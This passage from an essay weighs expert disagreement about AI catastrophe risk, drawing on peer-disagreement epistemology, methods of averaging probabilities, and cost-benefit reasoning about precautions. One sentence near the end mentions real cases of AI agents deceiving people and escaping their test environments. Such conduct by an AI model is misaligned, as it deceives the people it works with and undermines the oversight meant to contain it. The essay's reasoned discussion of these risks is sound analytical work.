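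Track records are the most useful evidence, but mainly about how fast AI is progressing. They can still affect a reader's estimate of the danger, because the panel's experts gave a median 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose a reader accepts those medians and, for simplicity, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If the forecasters' repeated underestimates persuade her to raise the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, her estimate of the risk should rise from 3.6% to 6%. That increase is much smaller than she would need to agree with Soares, and it depends on the experts being right about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

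## How far to change your own estimate

A reader who has weighed the arguments and the people making them will probably reach her own estimate, and many well-informed researchers will disagree with it. She can't use Aumann's theorem to decide how to respond, because its assumptions fail in the AI dispute. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how far disagreement alone should change someone's view.

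### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that you and four friends add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it equally. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, but one of your friends gets $45. You have both done this many times, and when your answers differed, you were each right about half the time. Neither of you is unusually tired tonight or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now find $43 and $45 about equally likely.

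Your friend here is an epistemic peer, someone who knows as much about the question as you do and reasons about it as well. Conciliationism is the view that when a peer disagrees with you, you should move your estimate substantially towards theirs.

A more relaxed view is that two peers can each keep their own opinion because both are reasonable. Christensen objects with a case about two doctors who have studied the same patient. One thinks the illness has a 65% chance of requiring an excruciating treatment, and the other thinks the chance is 35%. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports 35% just as well, it seems wrong to go ahead with the treatment.

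Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends giving a peer's verdict the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend watch horse races, and whenever you disagree about which horse won, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70, and you would conclude that you are the better judge without having checked any results. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you should have been only 50% confident each time.

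For this to work, you have to judge your friend's reliability without using the reasoning you disagree about. Christensen calls this requirement Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Without it, you could dismiss any number of experts by saying that they disagree with you, you are right, and so they must be wrong.

Under Independence, you can still consider how the disagreement arose. If you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend says $280, you can stick with $28. Even before the meal, you would have expected that if one of you gave an absurd-looking answer, that person had probably made the mistake.

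### A researcher who loses an exchange

Suppose Mina, a safety researcher, is 80% confident that today's safety training would fail in a superintelligence. Omar, whom she considers a peer, is only 20% confident of this. After they argue for a day, Mina has no answer to Omar's last two points, but she still thinks he is wrong.

Under Elga's rule, Mina should ask what she would have said before she thought about the question. If she and Omar disagreed and she ran out of replies, what is the chance that she would be right? If Omar is a champion debater who usually has the last word, running out of replies is only weak evidence that she's wrong, and she might say 50%. If he isn't, she might say 35%. She can't stay at 80% just because she assumes his points must be wrong somewhere.

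Elga allows an exception, which he explains with two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and much of the rest of ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she does not consider Beth a peer on abortion. If Ann set all of those questions aside, she would have almost nothing left to judge Beth's reliability by. Elga concludes that Ann doesn't have to give Beth's opinion on abortion as much weight as her own.

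Mina could make the same argument if she and Omar also disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, how fast they will improve, and whether companies will notice the danger. Many disputes between the concerned and sceptical camps are like this. Under conciliationism, people who disagree most deeply therefore have to move least, and both sides can use the exception to ignore each other. People who agree about most things have less excuse to do so. Lifland and Carlsmith, for example, had more common ground than Kokotajlo and Thorstad, and so more reason to move towards each other. Elga also thinks that, even with the exception, most people should defer to others much more than they do.

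### Does it matter who was right to begin with?

On steadfast views, a person can sometimes keep their original confidence when a peer disagrees. The philosopher Thomas Kelly used to defend such a view. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), he asked whether you can rationally hold a belief that others reject if you have no discernible advantage over them. He answered that it depends mostly on who has judged the evidence correctly. If Mina has, she can stay at 80%, and Omar should adopt her view. But Omar could also claim that he is the one who judged it correctly.

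Kelly later changed his mind about part of this. His *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each of them independently declares it unsound. The proof is correct, but Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain of it. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's verdict should already have lowered it a little.

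He still rejects the rule that peers should always meet in the middle. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20% in some claim. One person correctly arrives at 20%, and a peer misreads the evidence and arrives at 80%. If they meet at 50%, the original evidence seems to no longer matter. The result is even worse if both misread the evidence and arrive at 70% and 90%, because they would then settle on 80% and feel reassured. Two members of the same camp who compare their estimates of AI risk could easily do this.

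Christensen replies that meeting in the middle is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. It can't correct mistakes someone made with the rest of the evidence, and he never meant it to.

Kelly's later position, which he calls the total evidence view, is that what someone should believe depends on both the original evidence and what their peers make of it. Mina should end up between 50% and 80% if the evidence favours her, but below 50% if it favours Omar.

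This view seems closer to the truth than either of the simpler ones, but it is harder to apply because Mina doesn't know which case she is in. It implies that peers' opinions should count for more when the original evidence is weak or hard to assess. A proof is close to the strongest evidence anyone can have. Mina's evidence about superintelligence is much weaker, so she should give more weight to a peer's doubts than the mathematician should.

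She should also avoid counting Omar's opinion twice. She knew before the debate that he disagreed, and may have allowed for it in her 80%. If so, only what she learned that day should move her further, mainly the two points she couldn't answer. A good test is whether she would have found them convincing from a colleague in her own camp.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many capable philosophers reject the equal weight view. So anyone who accepts the view should, by their own rule, become less confident in it. This is a reason not to apply any of these rules too mechanically.

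### Should you just follow the experts?

Most readers of the AI dispute know much less than the researchers, so they are not the researchers' peers. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should nearly always adopt the view of an idealised expert consensus, whatever they personally find convincing. The consensus is idealised in that it corrects for the experts' biases and for how much each expert knows.

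Lewis starts with two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam gives an 80% chance that it is, and Beatrice gives 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees would make the smallest errors on average by saying 60%, the midpoint, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. The midpoint already takes account of what Adam knows about the leaves, because his 80% reflects it. If he adjusted the 60% back towards his own view, he would be counting that knowledge twice.

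When the other person knows far more than you, Lewis thinks you should go nearly all the way to their view, just as you would ignore a sundial if you had an atomic clock. If the experts are divided, you should not be confident in any answer, and a few months of reading doesn't entitle you to pick a side. When people object that the experts are biased, Lewis asks, "How are you better?" Ideology may distort professional economists' judgment, for example, but it also distorts the judgment of amateurs, who know less economics.

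Yudkowsky published a book-length case against this kind of modesty, also in 2017. He mainly argues that institutions sometimes reward experts for things other than being right, so a careful outsider can do better, and that the outsider can sometimes tell when this has happened. Even people who accept the first claim can doubt the second. A reader concerned about AI risk may suspect that AI companies reward optimism, and a sceptical reader may suspect that safety organisations reward alarm. Both suspicions are reasonable, but neither shows that the reader would do better than the people they suspect.

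Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, has a more practical objection. In a public conversation with Lewis, the two agreed about much of the theory, but Habryka thought that people who simply tried to follow it would often go wrong (Lewis and Habryka, 2018). One problem is deciding who the experts are. For example, most theologians and most philosophers of religion believe in God, but most philosophers don't. Lewis admitted that people can "gerrymander" the group of experts to get the answer they want. Another problem is that if everyone defers to everyone else, a mistake can spread through a whole community, as in a market panic.

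Habryka also cares more about people's methods than their experience. He compares a builder who has learned by trial and error which structures stay up with a physicist who understands forces but has watched only one building go up. He would trust the physicist more with the next building. Lewis replied that people with better methods should be able to show it with a record of correct predictions, and that he rarely sees such records.

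In the AI dispute, a reader who wants to defer to experts has to choose which ones, and her choice will largely determine her answer. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of the extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's, and the concerned specialists in the 2023 study ended with much higher estimates than either. Lewis's advice is still useful, because a reader who can't justify her choice of experts shouldn't be nearly certain of either doom or safety. She can depart further from the experts if her own predictions about AI have a good record, but most people have never tracked theirs.

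### Is disagreement a sign of an immature field?

Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to assess the arguments for themselves. They also write in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!* that the disagreement among experts suggests AI research is still at the stage of alchemy. They think practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe, while leading AI scientists can't agree on anything comparable about superintelligence.

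Yudkowsky and Soares accept that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. When physicists were arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding how it works. AI is different because developers grow their systems through training, and can make them more capable without understanding what happens inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists arguing about the basics while setting off larger and larger explosions.

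A sceptic might instead think that researchers disagree because superintelligence is still too distant to study, or because nobody can reliably predict what it would do. In the second case, MIRI's prediction of extinction deserves no more trust than LeCun's prediction of safety.

The idea that superintelligence is too distant to study was more persuasive before AI's recent advances. But predictions are still unreliable, so disagreement alone doesn't justify a high estimate. A reader would also need a reason to think that powerful systems nobody understands are likely to be dangerous.

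### Combining 20% and 0.12%

Suppose a reader decides to give equal weight to the two groups studied by Rosenberg and colleagues, whose final medians were 20% (concerned) and 0.12% (sceptical). The simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

She could instead average the log odds, the logarithms of the odds. This is the same as multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, so the combined odds are

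√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

which is a probability of about 1.7%.

The average is six times as high, even though the reader has used the same opinions and weighted them equally. The choice of method can therefore change an estimate more than years of new evidence, since even the best shared crux in the 2023 study would have raised Yael's estimate by only about a third.

The two methods also react differently when someone changes their estimate:

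| Estimates | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.012% | 10% | 0.54% |
| 40% and 0.12% | 20% | 2.8% |

The average of probabilities depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If one of two people says 90%, the result is at least 45%, however good the other person's reasons are for being less worried. The average of log odds is sensitive to very small estimates, and a single estimate of exactly 0% makes the result 0%. This sensitivity is a serious weakness here because people find it hard to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

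Averaging probabilities makes sense if the reader thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which. She then considers 20% and 0.12% equally likely to be the right estimate, so her own estimate is their average, about 10%.

Averaging log odds makes more sense if both groups are making imperfect attempts to weigh the same evidence. It also gives the same result whether the reader averages before or after updating on new evidence, provided everyone agrees how strong that evidence is. Suppose the new evidence is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The two groups should then move from 20% and 0.12% to 50% and 0.48%. If the reader averages the new probabilities, she gets 25%, but if she averages the original ones and then updates, she gets 31%. With log odds, she gets 6.5% either way.

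The concerned and sceptical groups seem to hold different theories of how the world works, which is a reason to average their probabilities. But a reader who finds one theory more plausible should give that group's probability more weight. If she gives the sceptics three times as much weight as the concerned group, the average falls to about 5%.

Both methods give the wrong answer when people confirm each other's work. Christensen describes being 92% confident of something, after allowing for a possible mistake, and then learning that a peer is 91% confident. Either method would lower his confidence slightly. But the peer's result suggests that he didn't make a mistake, so his confidence should rise above 92%.

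#### How many opinions are there?

The reader also has to decide how many separate opinions she is combining. If ten concerned researchers say 20% and one sceptic says 0.12%, and she counts all eleven equally, the average is 18% and the log-odds method gives 13%. If the ten learned their view from the same source, she should count them as closer to one opinion, which brings the average back towards 10% and the log-odds result back towards 1.7%.

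Lewis notes that the average of 100 independent guesses should have only about a tenth of one person's typical error. That advantage disappears quickly when people make the same mistakes. If everyone's errors have the same correlation ρ with everyone else's, then n people are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8 independent people and 100 are worth 1.98. No crowd, however large, would be worth more than two.

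Nobody has measured this correlation for AI researchers, but it is probably high within each camp, because members share sources and habits of reasoning. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that almost all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly concludes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

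When people defer to others, their estimates can look more independent than they are. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example in which Adam's estimate is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%. Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing Adam's estimate, but Adam doesn't change his. Charlie then forms his own estimate, also 40%, and averages it with theirs. If he uses Beatrice's new figure, he gets 60% instead of the 53% he would get from their three original estimates, because her new figure already includes part of Adam's view. Researchers could prevent this double counting by publishing two figures, one for what they think on their own and one that takes other people's views into account.

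#### What a single number leaves out

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from the think tank CSET, Lohn (2026) argues that probabilities like these mix up evidence and ignorance. He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides you haven't seen. From the visible sides alone, you might say there is a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. But you know of only one star on six sides, so your evidence for a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could all have stars too, so the chance could plausibly be as high as 4/6.

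Two people could both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% even though one has plenty of evidence and the other has almost none. In each case, a quarter of the evidence might point to catastrophe and the rest to safety. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The person with little evidence should expect to change their mind more as research comes in, and so has more reason to pay for research and to avoid irreversible decisions.

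### Acting before anyone settles the dispute

People can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree on what to do about it. Some sceptics in the 2023 study thought a 1% risk was high, and even the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% means nearly ten million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it anyway. It argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is at least a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop a technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. This is a weaker condition than a 1% chance of extinction, because people might well survive the technology.

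One commenter replied that AI safety already gets plenty of attention, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. The second objection is weaker now that researchers can study real cases of agents deceiving people and escaping their test environments. But the commenter was right that a large risk doesn't justify a precaution that won't work.

A rough calculation shows when the size of the risk matters. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, however large or small the risk is. The precaution's expected benefit is then the probability of catastrophe × 0.1 × 10,000.

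| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 1? | Worth a cost of 50? | Worth a cost of 300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 1.2 | yes | no | no |
| 1.7% (average of log odds) | 17 | yes | no | no |
| 10% (average of probabilities) | 100 | yes | yes | no |
| 20% (concerned) | 200 | yes | yes | no |

Everyone should accept the precaution that costs 1 unit and reject the one that costs 300. Their dispute affects the decision only for the one that costs 50, where even the choice of averaging method changes the answer. Disagreement about whether a precaution works can matter just as much. If a precaution removed only a thousandth of the risk, its benefit would be at most 2 units, even by the concerned group's estimate.

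Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for goals that people can share despite such disputes. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people to live alongside it while keeping meaningful control over their own lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build that way of life. Yuan (2026), in a Fudan University summary of the same title, highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

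A sceptic who expects AI to develop like electricity, without a catastrophe, still has reason to want people to keep control of it and rival powers not to fight over it. People can agree on several practical measures without settling the dispute. Companies can protect their most capable models from theft, which matters whether the worry is takeover or ordinary crime. Governments can require companies to report serious incidents and can fund the measurements that would show who is right. They can also keep AI from controlling critical systems, as both teams in the *AI 2027* exchange recommended.

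But people who agree on goals can still disagree about how much to give up for them. A long international halt to frontier AI development would delay new medicines and economic growth, and would require countries to inspect each other's data centres. Someone who shares Soares's estimate could reasonably accept those drawbacks, while someone who shares the sceptics' median probably would not. Supporters of a halt therefore have to defend a high estimate of the risk, or show that the drawbacks would be much smaller than critics think.
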